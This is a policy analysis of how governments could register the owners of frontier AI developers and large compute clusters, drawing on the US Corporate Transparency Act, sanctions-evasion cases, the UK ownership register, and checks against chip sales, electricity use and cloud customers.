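The European Union's 2023 energy efficiency directive requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report every year. The operator must report the names of the owner and operator, the location, the installed power and the energy used, but does not have to name the owner's shareholders. In the Northgate example, officials would learn about Northgate but not who owns it.

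A power trigger can't distinguish AI from other computing. A bank's data centre full of ordinary servers has to report, even though it couldn't train a frontier model. But officials can check power against an electricity meter, and a company can't easily run a large cluster without a grid connection or a power plant. The British bill, which would bring data centres under cyber security regulation, covers too many parties in the same way. It sets a higher trigger for companies that run a data centre only for themselves. That makes sense for protecting public services, but an AI register should include a developer training a secret model in its own building.

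Malaysia has chosen a measure closer to AI. Its trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centres will have to disclose their GPU imports as well as their power use, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Disclosing imports adds little work because each shipment already passes through customs. But the importer may be a distributor or leasing company, so officials would still need to ask who owns the chips after delivery.

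The draft treaty goes furthest. It would require governments to register and monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s, a number that fits in two ordinary servers. This low threshold fits the treaty's aim of stopping certain research everywhere, since a determined group could connect many small clusters. It would also cover many university departments and ordinary businesses.

### How many filers each trigger would reach

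No public register lists every large AI cluster, but Epoch AI's figures give a rough upper limit on their number. If computing power equal to 12 million H100s is 27% of the world total, the total equals about 44 million H100s. Dividing that total by a reporting rule's size threshold gives the largest number of clusters that could exceed the threshold.

| Size trigger | Most clusters that could exceed it worldwide |
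|---|---|
| 50,000 H100s | About 890 |
| 758 H100s | About 59,000 |
| 385 H100s | About 115,000 |
| 16 H100s | About 2.8 million |

The real numbers must be much lower, because the largest sites are far above these triggers. The roughly 60 very large data centres that Epoch AI counted in July 2026 average 200,000 H100s each. The remaining 32 million H100s could form at most about 650 clusters of 50,000, so the ceiling at that trigger is closer to 700 than 890. The ceiling for power triggers excludes data centres without AI chips, which would also have to file.

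There are far fewer owners than clusters. If the five largest American owners still hold 71% of the world's AI compute, everyone else has the equivalent of about 13 million H100s, enough for at most 260 more owners with 50,000 each. Chips are unevenly spread among those owners too, so the actual number of owners that large is probably a few dozen. Special-purpose companies could increase that number, since each one that holds title to a large batch of chips would count as a separate owner.

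Developers are harder to count because many no longer publish their training compute. In 2024 Commerce expected at most 15 American companies to exceed its triggers. The five developers in the earlier New York table almost certainly qualify today. A reasonable guess is that between ten and 40 developers worldwide have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. New York's published list of large developers should provide a better count from January 2027, though the law's revenue floor will exclude some start-ups.

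Lowering the compute trigger would quickly increase the number of parties covered. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found more than 30 models above 10^25 operations. At the rental price used earlier, a training run of that size costs about $14 million. A run of 10^23 operations costs about $140,000, which many companies and universities can afford.

### The Corporate Transparency Act

The largest American experiment with a wide ownership rule was the Corporate Transparency Act. Congress passed it in January 2021, as part of a defence bill, to identify the people behind shell companies, which have few or no real operations and can hide who owns money or property. The original rule, *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* (2022) from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), gives the example of a 255-foot yacht that Spanish police froze in 2022. American prosecutors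 alleged that the sanctioned Russian businessman Viktor Vekselberg had used shell companies to hide his interest in it.

#### Who had to file

Under the act, a company had to name as a beneficial owner every individual who owned at least 25% of it or exercised "substantial control" over it. The law firm Skadden (2022) pointed out that the rule did not cap the number of names.

Twenty-three types of company were exempt, including listed companies, banks, insurers and "large operating companies", which had more than 20 full-time employees in the United States, more than $5 million in sales and a physical American office. Bilzin Sumberg's *FinCEN Issues Final Rule Implementing CTA* (2022) explains that these companies were already substantially regulated.

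Those exemptions suited a rule against money laundering, but an AI register would need nearly the opposite. OpenAI and most other frontier developers would have been exempt as large operating companies. A special-purpose company with no employees and billions of dollars' worth of chips would probably have had to file, unless another exemption applied.

Congress was stricter about foreign owners. A dormant company could claim an exemption only if no foreign person owned any part of it, which FinCEN calls a "zero-threshold" bar. An AI rule could similarly require private developers to report every foreign investor but only large domestic ones. A listed company couldn't comply, because it doesn't know the nationality of everyone who buys its shares.

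#### What it was expected to cost

FinCEN expected more than 32 million filings in the first year, then about 5 million from new companies and over 14 million updates in each later year, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2022). It estimated that most companies would spend $85.14 on their first report. It put the total first-year cost at $21.7 billion for initial reports and another $1 billion for updates. The initial reports would therefore cost about $670 each on average, nearly eight times the estimate for a typical company.

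Companies with complicated ownership account for much of the difference. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) estimates that filing would take 90 minutes for a company with a simple structure and 650 minutes for one with a complex structure. Reading the form and understanding the requirement would take 300 of those 650 minutes.

#### The courts and the deadline

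The duty to file began in January 2024, and most existing companies had until 1 January 2025. On 3 December 2024 a federal judge in Texas blocked the act nationwide. An appeals court restored it on 23 December, and another panel of the same court blocked it again on 26 December, as the trucking magazine Land Line's *BOI reporting* (2026) recounts. The Supreme Court lifted that order in January 2025, but a second Texas order kept the deadline on hold until 18 February. Companies then had until 21 March to file.

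They never reached that deadline. On 2 March 2025 the Treasury announced that it would stop enforcing the act against American citizens and companies. CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law* reports that the day before, Elon Musk, then an adviser to the president, answered a comedian's request to get the rule scrapped by saying he could look into it. The Treasury didn't respond when CBS asked whether Musk had contacted the department.

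An interim rule of 26 March exempted every company formed in the United States. Foreign companies registered to do business in the country still had to file, but could leave out their American owners. FinCEN estimated that about 20,000 existing companies would remain covered and that the change would save about $9 billion a year. Companies had already spent about $9 billion, roughly 40% of the expected first-year cost.

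The interim rule took its cost estimates from the 2022 rule, but the Treasury had changed its judgement of the benefits. In 2022 it had treated ownership reports from American companies as essential to investigators, and in 2025 the Treasury secretary concluded that they "would not be highly useful". The government had not measured the benefits either time. FinCEN admitted that it had not been able to do the analysis needed to estimate the value of the information, and that its earlier estimates were partly speculative.

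The act survived its main constitutional challenge in December 2025, when a federal appeals court reversed an Alabama ruling against it. The court found the act within Congress's power to regulate commerce and consistent with the ban on unreasonable searches (Hardy, Granwell and Danch, 2025, *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of Corporate Transparency Act*). By then the Treasury had exempted nearly everyone the act covered. Government lawyers used the exemption to defend the act, arguing that the act now plainly concerned foreign commerce, according to Bloomberg Government's *Corporate Transparency Act Block Lifted After Trump Rule Shakeup*.

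#### The position in late 2026

FinCEN made the exemptions permanent in August 2026. It also announced a one-time deletion of the information American companies and individuals had already submitted. Information about Americans submitted after 10 February 2027 will stay in the database (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, 2026, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*). American companies had filed about 15 million reports, according to CBS News.

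Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October. National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions* (2026) summarises their main argument, that Congress never allowed the Treasury to exempt more than 99.9% of filers. The states also point out that a foreign company can avoid the remaining duty by setting up an American subsidiary. In November two county prosecutors, from Minnesota and Arizona, sued separately. Both groups are asking the courts to cancel the exemptions and stop the deletion.

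The exemptions remain in force for now. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether FinCEN has begun deleting records. Banks still have to ask corporate customers who their owners are when they open an account, but the law requires FinCEN to revise that rule too.

### Whether the same thing would happen to an AI register

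The cost argument doesn't apply to frontier AI. If 50 developers and cluster owners each spent $100,000 a year on filings, the total would be $5 million, less than 0.025% of what FinCEN expected companies to spend on initial reports in the first year. SpaceX and Google are not the small businesses "owned by hard-working American taxpayers" that the Treasury cited to defend its exemptions, and even Commerce's 2024 estimate of 5,000 hours a year was trivial for companies of their size.

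This advantage depends on a high size threshold. A threshold of 758 H100s would bring small cloud companies into the register, and a threshold of 16 would bring in people much like those who fought the Corporate Transparency Act. A government that wants more information can therefore require more from large filers before it adds small ones.

The argument about usefulness is harder to dismiss. In its final rule, the Treasury argued that "indiscriminate collection" would not give investigators highly valuable information. The two prosecutors reply that nobody can know in advance which company will need scrutiny, so collecting the information before anyone needs it is what makes it valuable. They argue that without the database, investigators have to subpoena one bank after another and often get thin or inaccurate answers.

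The prosecutors' argument is weaker for the best-known AI developers than for shell companies, because officials already know who these developers are and could write to them when a question came up. The argument is stronger for a special-purpose company that nobody has heard of, or when time is short. A court order for bank records can take weeks, while someone can copy a set of model weights in hours.

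A frontier AI register would also face political risk. One administration used only its rule-making power to exempt almost everyone from a law that had passed with bipartisan support. An AI register would have fewer filers, but they would be much richer and better connected than the owner of a haulage firm. Legislators could make a repeat less likely by listing the exemptions in the statute and barring officials from adding more. That would remove a quick way to fix a rule that had caught too many people, a serious drawback in a field where a size trigger can go out of date within a year or two.

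### Privacy, trade secrets and security

The calculation so far leaves out the harm the register itself could do. A company may report accurate information at little expense and still suffer if the wrong person reads it.

Investors' privacy is mainly a problem at low ownership thresholds. A 1% rule could include early employees and family trusts that have no power over a developer. At Anthropic's valuation when it listed, a 1% stake would be worth about $11 billion, so a leaked home address could expose the investor to extortion. Reports under the Corporate Transparency Act included an image of each owner's identity document, which companies had to collect before filing.

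FinCEN offered a partial solution that an AI register could copy. An individual could send personal details directly to FinCEN, receive an identifying number, and give companies only that number. FinCEN expected people to use the number partly because fewer companies would hold their data. Under an AI register with the same system, an investor in six developers would submit a passport once, and officials could see that the same number appeared in six filings.

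Trade secrets are more of a concern for filings about clusters. A list of everyone with rights at one site could show a developer how much computing power its rivals rent and when their contracts end. Investment agreements attached to a filing could reveal what a supplier charges or which decisions an investor can veto. McKernon and colleagues want their proposed model registry kept confidential for reasons like these. The European Union publishes its data centre reports only as aggregated figures, and operators don't have to disclose trade secrets. That exception works for energy statistics, but an ownership register with a broad exception for trade secrets would miss many of the agreements that show who has control.

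The most serious harm would come from a leak to thieves or a hostile state. Large clusters are hard to hide, and researchers already find them using satellite images and planning documents, so a foreign intelligence service would learn little from a leaked list of the 60 largest sites. It would learn more from a list of small sites or a record of which data centres hold copies of unreleased weights. The security risk of a register therefore rises as the size threshold falls, even though each additional site is less important.

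A government can include the risk of a leak in the same calculation. Suppose the wide rule has a 1% chance each year of a leak that causes $2 billion more damage than a leak under the deep rule. That adds $20 million to its expected annual cost, so the wide rule would be the better choice only if the harm of a missed owner exceeded $62 million, rather than $42 million. These figures are also invented, but the expected damage from a small chance of a serious leak can plausibly exceed the entire cost of filling in the forms.

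Officials could limit the damage by keeping owners' names, site locations and weight storage in separate databases, linked by a number that few people can look up. They could also delete old filings on a schedule to protect investors who have sold their stakes. Deletion also removes the history of former owners, so officials should keep filings for at least five years, the length of New York's look-back.

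## Evasion and the checking of filings

The cost comparison in the previous section assumed that every filing is true. But an owner who wants to stay hidden can rearrange a holding before the filing date, and a filer can leave a name out. Most of the public evidence on how people do this comes from sanctions cases, because the owners had a lot to lose and investigators later reconstructed what they had done.

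### Stakes that fall below the line

A person under American sanctions has an obvious reason to own less than half of a company, since OFAC blocks any company in which that person owns 50% or more. Financial Advisor's *Russian Billionaires Reshape Their Fortunes While They Can* describes selling shares to get under that threshold as popular. Financial Advisor reports that Mikhail Fridman, co-founder of the investment firm LetterOne, gave up control of at least three British companies two days after the European Union sanctioned him, and that the shares went to a former LetterOne employee. Kharon's *Divestments of Companies Owned by Sanctioned Russian Billionaire* found that past and current managers of Viktor Vekselberg's Renova Group had taken over his shares in several companies.

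A stake just below a threshold doesn't prove that the owner meant to evade it. LexBlog's *Sanctions Compliance Beyond the 50% Rule* discusses the Indian refiner Nayara, in which the Russian oil company Rosneft held just under 50%. Business partners can settle on 49% for ordinary reasons, such as a local limit on foreign ownership.

When an owner's stake falls below a threshold, regulators do not treat the new percentage as conclusive. Under the EU guidance in Mondaq's *EU FAQ Clarifies 50% Rule for Russia-Related Sanctions*, a company may stay under sanctions after a sanctioned owner cuts its stake to below 50%. According to LexBlog, the United States lifted sanctions on the energy and metals group En+ only after changes reduced both its owner's shareholding and his control.

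An AI register could similarly count a stake as the seller's for a year after its sale, unless the seller showed that the buyer was independent. But honest sellers would stay in filings about companies they had left, and officials would have to weigh evidence about every sale. New York's list of former owners is a milder version that requires no such judgement.

### Whether owners cluster just below a threshold

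Economists can detect this behaviour with a bunching study, which *Searching for Smurfs* (2023) explains. They use the number of people far from a threshold to estimate how many would be near it if it had no effect, then compare that estimate with the actual number. Suppose about 100 investors hold each whole percentage from 15% to 23% and from 27% to 35%. If 300 hold 24% and almost none hold 25% or 26%, about 200 have probably kept their stakes down to avoid a 25% threshold.

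No published study appears to have measured bunching just below 25% or 50% of a company's shares. Britain's register of people with significant control covers only stakes above 25% and records them in broad bands, so it cannot show this bunching. Ownership also clusters at round numbers for reasons unrelated to evasion. Jofre and Knobel (2025), in *Insights from the United Kingdom’s People with Significant Control register*, found several hundred thousand British companies with two owners in the same band, most likely because each owns half. A researcher would need exact stakes from before and after a threshold took effect to tell equal partners from evaders.

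The closest evidence is a preliminary study of ownership changes around the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Nicolazzo and Anastasio (2024), in *Framing and detecting EU targeted sanctions evasion and circumvention techniques*, matched the EU and American sanctions lists against a commercial company database. They found that 342 sanctioned parties had links to 9,866 European companies in December 2021, mostly indirect ones through directorships. They then compared the ownership of eight companies in December 2021 and September 2022.

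In three of the eight cases, a politician passed the company to relatives or an associate. The other five involved industrialists or businessmen and were more complicated. In one, several Cypriot companies took over a Swiss company's shares. One of the Cypriot companies had links to a relative of the original owner, and trustees controlled the others.

None of the eight descriptions involves someone who kept a stake just under a threshold. The sanctioned owners seem to have transferred their holdings to others, at least on paper. Eight cases are too few to show how common this is, especially since the study favoured structures that were easy to reconstruct, and at least one transfer came before the invasion. But if the pattern is typical, lowering a threshold from 25% to 5% would catch few determined evaders, because an owner with nothing in their own name is below both.

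Some owners also move their holdings to countries that require less disclosure. Gallemore, Kim, Olbert and Taghaddosinejad (listed as the research team in University of Mannheim's *Updated Working Paper*) traced 71 companies controlled by Russian oligarchs through about 1,800 affiliates in 100 countries. Gelfand (2026) reports in *Why Sanctions Failed to Restrain Russia's Oligarchs* that the share of these companies in tax havens rose from 5% in 2009 to 30% in 2023. Sanctioned firms subject to EU ownership disclosure rules increased their tax-haven subsidiaries by 55% to 200% compared with sanctioned firms that were not.

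Kim and his colleagues recommend that countries adopt the same disclosure rules, which would need the cooperation of governments that profit from secrecy. A government running an AI register has an easier option, because it regulates the developer or cluster operator at the end of the ownership chain. It could reject any filing in which the chain stops at a company that won't name its owners. Some legitimate investment funds would then have to break confidentiality promises or sell their stakes.

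### Nominees, relatives and parallel funds

OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) describes several owners who gave up property only on paper. Vladimir Potanin, one of Russia's richest men, transferred a Cypriot company to four foundations in Liechtenstein, each for the benefit of one of his four young children. OFAC concluded that he still had an interest and stopped the foundations' money from moving through American banks. If each foundation had held exactly a quarter of the company, nobody would have had to be named under a rule that applied a threshold of "more than 25%" to each foundation separately.

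A nominee who legally owns the shares might keep them, so evaders have a reason to choose relatives and old employees. *Oligarch Networks*, by Earle, Gehlbach and colleagues, describes this as a trade-off between opacity and loyalty in its study of Ukrainian oligarchs. A distant nominee hides the owner better but is more likely to betray them.

This makes it sensible to add relatives' stakes together, as the British investment act does. The rule removes the safest nominees, so an evader has to trust someone riskier. But it also treats estranged siblings as if they were acting together, and a developer may have no lawful way to find out who its investors' relatives are. British company law partly solves this second problem by letting a company freeze the shares of an investor who ignores its questions about ownership. The RAISE Act gives New York's developers no such power.

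A holding can also be split among parallel funds that have no family connection. If one manager runs three funds that each own 4% of a developer, a 5% threshold applied to each fund separately misses the combined 12% holding. A rule can instead combine the holdings of all funds for which the same person makes decisions, but it would also cover large index-fund managers at nearly every listed company, including many they have no interest in running.

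Campaigners would deal with all of these structures by removing the threshold. Tax Justice Network's *New report on how to fix beneficial ownership frameworks* (2023) recommends naming every individual with at least one share or vote, as Argentina and Ecuador do. This wouldn't expose a nominee who lies, and a listed company can't name every shareholder.

A narrower proposal from Tax Justice Network (2017) would suit AI developers better. If nobody reaches the threshold, the company names its four largest shareholders, or more if several are tied. Under a 25% rule, Anthropic might name nobody on the basis of shares, but the proposal would almost certainly require it to name Amazon and Google. Filings would include a few extra names, some of them investors with no influence.

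### Exposure without shares

An investor can profit from a company's shares without holding any. In a total return swap, a bank pays the investor any rise in the share price plus the dividends, and the investor pays the bank a fee and any fall in the price. The bank usually buys the shares to protect itself, so its name appears on the register. The investor has no formal vote, but the bank may vote to please a good client and may sell the investor the shares when the swap ends.

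Schouten (2009), in *The Case for Mandatory Ownership Disclosure*, calls this "hidden ownership". The American 5% rule does not easily cover it because, as Bell (2024) explains, the rule depends on the power to vote or sell a share, not on who receives the profit. The rule also covers a right to acquire shares within 60 days, but a swap that pays only cash gives no such right.

In the best-known court case, *CSX v. TCI*, the London hedge fund TCI had used swaps to build up a large exposure to the American railway company CSX before trying to change its board. In 2008 a federal judge treated TCI as the beneficial owner of the banks' shares because it had used the swaps to avoid reporting. On appeal, the judges could not agree on when such a swap should count as beneficial ownership. Archegos, a private investment firm, later used swaps with several banks to build huge positions in a few listed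 companies. Few people outside the firm knew the full size of these positions until it collapsed in March 2021, and each bank had seen only its own part.

A rule that counts economic exposure as well as votes would have revealed both positions, but it would also produce reports about traders who are betting on a price for a week and have no interest in the company. *Disclosure Regulation and Corporate Acquisitions* found that tighter disclosure requirements can also raise the cost of acquisitions and slow takeovers, presumably because other shareholders demand more once they know someone is buying. An AI register could limit the number of reports by covering only large exposures that last several months.

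The opposite arrangement, which Schouten calls "empty voting", leaves someone with votes but little money at risk. A percentage rule that counts votes will cover this person, but an official reading the filing may wrongly assume that they want the company to do well.

### Control after a paper transfer

A control test should in theory catch all of these arrangements, since it depends on who makes the decisions. In practice, courts and filers rely on votes because votes are easy to prove. Laster (2026), in *How to Evaluate Non Majority Control Part II*, describes a line of cases in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, that gave little weight to influence other than voting power. In effect, judges rarely treated a shareholder with less than 35% as a controller, and they regularly dismissed claims before either side had gathered evidence.

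Declarations on the British register are similarly weighted toward shares and votes. Jofre and Knobel report that only 4.2% of the interests companies had declared by June 2024 were "other influence or control", compared with 41% for shares and nearly 32% for votes. Many British companies have one owner who holds everything, so a low figure is natural, but it also suggests that few filers volunteer the names of people who give orders informally.

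OFAC looks for such people through their behaviour. One sanctioned oligarch put his private jet in a trust for his wife and kept flying in it. Other warning signs in OFAC's guidance include a sale at an unusual price, a buyer with no experience of the business, a transfer just before or after the owner was sanctioned, and vague answers about the former owner's role. No single sign is decisive, and OFAC tells companies to consider them together.

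Officials could ask who paid for a stake in an AI developer, who receives the proceeds, and who attends meetings about new training runs or compute contracts. These questions cover more than a share register does, but they also make the law harder to follow. Davis Polk points out that OFAC's guidance relies on whether a person originally supplied the money and on whether they can influence decisions through intermediaries. The guidance doesn't explain how this fits with a 50% rule that concerns only ownership. An investor who has checked every percentage can therefore still be in breach.

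Databases have trouble with paper transfers too. OpenSanctions, which compiles data on sanctioned people and companies, now labels assets that a sanctioned company controls through a chain of shareholdings. Its *Down the ownership chain* (2026) explains that the label has no percentage threshold because reliable ownership figures are rare in most of the places that matter. A stake of any size therefore extends the chain, and users must decide whether it is large enough to worry about. But the chain stops when the records show that a shareholding has ended, so a convincing sham sale would remove the label.

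### Compute divided among companies and sites

Developers can avoid a size trigger by splitting compute into parts that each fall below it, much as investors can avoid reporting by keeping a stake just under the ownership threshold. For example, a developer might train a model with 0.8 × 10^26 operations and then improve it with another 0.4 × 10^26. Neither stage reaches a trigger of 10^26, but together they exceed it by 20%. This is why the New York and European laws count later training and export officials count linked data centres together.

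In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose fuller counting rules that cover all the computing a developer uses on a project, including discarded training runs and any "teacher" model whose outputs train the final one. They argue that DeepSeek's reported cost of under $6 million for its V3 model was misleading because it left out the cost of training the teacher. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, had recommended leaving out discarded branches and repeated calculations.

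Companies can also divide the work. Casper and colleagues would treat firms in a formal partnership as a single developer, which goes further than adding up affiliates' compute because partners may have no common owner. A developer can normally leave out the compute used to train an open model that it downloads for free. But it could exploit this by publishing its own half-trained model and then resuming training from the published version, so Casper and colleagues suggest counting the compute used for any model the same developer released in roughly the previous six months.

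A separate problem arises when someone further trains a model that is already over the threshold. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated the result as a new model if the extra training exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Otherwise, it would have counted as a version of the original.

The burden of counting everything is mostly bookkeeping. Developers run many experiments that contribute a little to several models, and no formula correctly divides them among those models. Casper and colleagues would accept reasonable estimates if the developer explained them in an itemised report that officials could audit. The researchers would also exempt work done only to make a model safer, so that counting it doesn't discourage developers from doing it. That exemption could itself become a loophole, because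 much safety training also makes a model more useful.

For clusters, the main rule against evasion is to add affiliates' chips together. This would also require filings from a company that owns many small, unconnected sites for ordinary business, even if none of them could train a frontier model. A networking condition like the one in Commerce's 2024 draft would exempt that company, but officials would need to check that the sites were really unconnected.

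### Copies of weights that no share register shows

Tarn Models could license its weights to a company abroad without selling any shares. Pell would still own all of Tarn, and every ownership filing would still be correct. The filings would also remain correct if an employee stole the weights or a cloud host kept a copy after its contract ended.

A government could require developers to report every organisation that holds a copy of a model's weights, and each new transfer within days. This would cover licences and hosting contracts, which are probably the most common ways for unreleased weights to leave a developer. It would not cover thefts the developer hasn't noticed, and a leak of the reports would help thieves by showing them who holds copies.

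Capability can be transferred without copying weights. A company that trains its own model on another model's outputs, as in the teacher arrangement above, ends up with different weights, so it has nothing to report under a rule about copies.

### What happened with the British register

Britain is the most instructive example of a government collecting ownership data without checking it. Its register of people with significant control opened in 2016. A company generally has to name anyone with more than 25% of its shares or votes, the right to appoint most of its board, or significant influence by other means.

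After removing dissolved companies and ended relationships, Jofre and Knobel found that the register in June 2024 held records on about 6.1 million companies and other entities and 5.2 million individual owners. About 1.2 million entities, or 20%, listed no individual, and 1.1 million of those had no ownership record at all. A company with five equal shareholders may lawfully have nobody to name, so the 20% isn't an error rate. The data don't show how many of the blanks were lawful.

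Other entries were plainly odd. One person appeared as the owner of 1,296 entities. Earlier investigations had linked the same person to a firm that sets up dormant companies for resale, so the entries might have been accurate until the companies were sold. One company listed 41 people as each holding between 25% and 50% of the votes, which would add up to at least 1,025%. Its name suggests a group of residents who manage their own building. If they have equal votes, each has about 2.4%, so none needed to be listed on that basis. Whoever completed the form probably misunderstood it.

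The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave Companies House, the registrar, powers to question and reject filings. Compulsory identity checks began in November 2025 for new directors and owners, with a year's transition for existing ones. Because Jofre and Knobel's data predate those checks, they provide a baseline but can't show whether accuracy has improved.

Identity checks could fix some of the problems in the baseline, because they make it harder to register an invented owner or borrow a stranger's name. But the person with 1,296 entities and all 41 residents are real people who could pass a check, as could a nominee with a valid passport. Simple arithmetic would have caught the 41 claims at filing. Comparing filings with the company's shareholder list would reveal some missing owners, but this is difficult in Britain because the lists are unstructured and kept separately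 from the register.

Jofre and Knobel work out what a normal company looks like and then search for outliers. This method works well with six million entities, most of them simple. An AI register with 50 filers would have no normal case to compare against, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are all unusual in different ways. But with only 50 filings, an official could read them all, along with the contracts behind them.

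### Checking clusters against sales, electricity and customers

Large clusters leave evidence outside the company that reports them, because chip makers have records of what they sold, to whom and when. If sales records show that a company bought 60,000 chips and its filing lists 20,000, an official can ask where the rest are. The difference may have a legitimate explanation, since owners resell chips, move them or keep spares. Sales records show only the first buyer, who may be a distributor.

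Electricity use gives a rough check on the number of chips an operator reports. At about 1.3 kilowatts each, 10,000 H100s need 13 megawatts before cooling. If an operator reported 10,000 H100s but its servers drew 65 megawatts, something else would be using the other 52. Officials couldn't identify it from the meter reading alone. They would also need to update the conversion regularly, because newer chips do more work per watt.

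Neither check identifies the people who rent a cluster. In 2023 American cloud companies had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed such a duty, modeled on the checks that banks make. Cloud companies would verify large customers, keep records, look for fraud, and report customers that matched a high-risk profile set by the government.

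The trigger would be the customer's total number of operations, which a cloud company can estimate from its bills. A customer that rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days uses 7.2 million chip-hours. At 40% of full speed, that is about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual frontier trigger. If the customer rented the same amount from nine other companies, it would reach 10^26 without any single provider knowing. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to cooperate with one another and with the government. They also recommend guidance on competition law, because rivals that share customer information could break it.

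Egan and Heim prefer these checks to a blanket ban on Chinese customers because a government can't recall a chip after export or control how the buyer uses it, while a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time. They accept that the scheme would miss models that developers train on their own chips, since no outside provider would be there to check. They suggest that large companies could keep similar records about their internal use.

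Parts of this proposal have become law indirectly. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies, partly under President Biden's executive order on AI. It had not finalised them when President Trump revoked that order a year later. The remote-access rule of November 2026 puts pressure on data centres abroad, but not those in the United States, to check their customers. Under the rule, chip suppliers keep the records, whereas Egan and Heim wanted cloud companies to report risky customers to officials.

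| Source | What it can confirm | What it can't confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholder list | Who holds the shares on record | Whether the holder is a nominee |
| Investment and loan agreements | Vetoes, board seats and lenders' rights | Agreements nobody disclosed |
| Chip sales records | The first buyer, the quantity and the date | Where the chips are now and who uses them |
| Electricity use | The largest number of chips a site could be running | Who owns the chips or what they are doing |
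| Customer checks | Who rents capacity and how much | The person behind a reseller, or the purpose of each job |
| Access logs for weights | Transfers through the developer's own systems | Stolen copies, or what a recipient did afterwards |

The checks are more useful together than separately, because an evader can fairly easily find a nominee to hold shares but will find it much harder to make the sales records, electricity use and rental contracts all agree with a false story. The checks are strongest on the facts that matter least for foreign control, such as whether a cluster exists and roughly how large it is, and none of them can detect a secret instruction from an investor.

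Nothing in the table can produce a complete list of who holds a model's weights. An inspector can confirm that a particular server has a copy by calculating a short code from the file, called a hash, and comparing it with the developer's. The hash changes completely if anyone alters a single number in the model, so it won't identify a modified copy. A search that finds nothing also leaves open whether there are copies on other machines. A developer can truthfully certify which copies it has authorised, and officials can check that statement against the developer's logs and contracts. A government that needs to know more than this has to rely on preventing theft, because a register can't detect a theft afterwards.

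### When a false filing is worth the fine

Rules differ in how quickly filers must report a change and what happens if they lie. The Corporate Transparency Act's original rules gave companies 30 days to update a filing, with civil penalties of up to $500 a day and up to two years in prison for wilful violations. New York sets no deadline in days and charges $1,000 a day, while Britain's investment act voids deals that go ahead without approval.

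American sanctions penalties can be far larger. In June 2025 OFAC fined GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, $215,988,868. The firm had knowingly managed a sanctioned oligarch's investment through his nephew between 2018 and 2021, and also failed to comply with a subpoena. The fine came four years after the firm stopped managing the investment, so even a successful investigation can be slow.

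For a company that cares only about money, a false filing pays if the gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. Suppose a secret foreign backer's investment is worth $50 million more to a developer than the next best offer, and officials have a 10% chance of discovering the backer. Hiding the backer then pays if the fine is less than $500 million.

- With one chance to discover the lie, the fine would have to exceed $500 million to make it unprofitable.
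- If officials check every year for five years, with the same 10% chance each time, the chance of discovery rises to 41% and the necessary fine falls to about $122 million.
- A penalty of $1,000 a day would come to about $1.8 million over those five years, even if it ran from the first day.

On these numbers, a daily penalty meant for late paperwork does almost nothing to deter a deliberate lie. With repeated checks, a much smaller fine would be enough, which is another reason for officials to keep old filings. Cancelling the investment could work better than either. If the backer's stake were worth $1 billion, a 41% chance of losing it would be an expected loss of $410 million, borne by the person with the most to hide. But cancellation would also hurt innocent employees and other investors, because the developer would suddenly have to replace $1 billion.

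Company directors may be more cautious than this sum implies, since they can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. A larger fine won't help an honest filer who has misunderstood the form, so a government could let filers correct mistakes without penalty for a fixed period and keep the heaviest penalties for those who knew the truth. It would then have to prove what they knew. This was possible in GVA's case because the firm had dealt with the nephew for years.

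## Combined tests, applied to one ownership structure

Percentage tests and control tests each miss some owners, so several American laws and proposals combine them. An owner who escapes one test may still meet another. Four of these designs produce quite different lists of owners for the same company.

### An invented developer and its owners

Larkfield is an invented AI developer with 100 shares and seven directors.

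| Holder | Shares | Votes | Share of votes | Other powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Novak, the founder | 8 | 80 | 52.6% | Her votes can elect three directors |
| Dunlin One, a fund | 24 | 24 | 15.8% | None |
| Dunlin Two, a fund | 24 | 24 | 15.8% | None |
| Corran Cloud | 20 | 0 | 0% | Supplies Larkfield's compute and holds a copy of its weights |
| Small investors, each under 5% | 24 | 24 | 15.8% | None |
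| Sedge Foundation | 0 | 0 | 0% | Appoints the other four directors |

Dunlin Capital manages the two funds and votes their shares. Corran runs the cluster, but Mere Leasing owns the chips. Four lenders each own 20% of Mere, and Corran owns the remaining 20%.

Under a 5% share threshold, Larkfield would name four holders: Novak, the two funds and Corran. At 25% it would name nobody, unless the rule combined the two funds' shares, which would give Dunlin Capital 48%. At 50% it would name nobody, even with the funds combined. A test based on a majority of votes would cover only Novak, with 80 votes out of 152, and a test based on the right to appoint most of the board would cover only Sedge. None of these tests would identify Mere, which has no stake in Larkfield.

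### A percentage or control, whichever applies

The simplest combination covers anyone who meets either a percentage test or a control test. The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency With Respect to Significant* (January 2024) proposed this combination for identity checks on foreign cloud customers. A customer's beneficial owner would have been any individual who exercised "substantial control" over it, or who owned or controlled at least 25% of it. The Corporate Transparency Act uses the same two tests. Commerce had not settled what "substantial control" should mean, the part of the test that mattered most for unusual companies, and asked the public for comment.

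Novak would qualify through her votes. Whoever personally runs Dunlin Capital probably would too, because that person directs 48% of the shares and the definition covers people who control an interest as well as people who own it. Corran and Sedge could not be beneficial owners, since only individuals count. Larkfield would have to look for a person who controls Sedge, but there may be no such person if Sedge's board decides by majority vote. The filing could then omit the body that chooses most of Larkfield's directors. A government could avoid this by letting filers name organisations.

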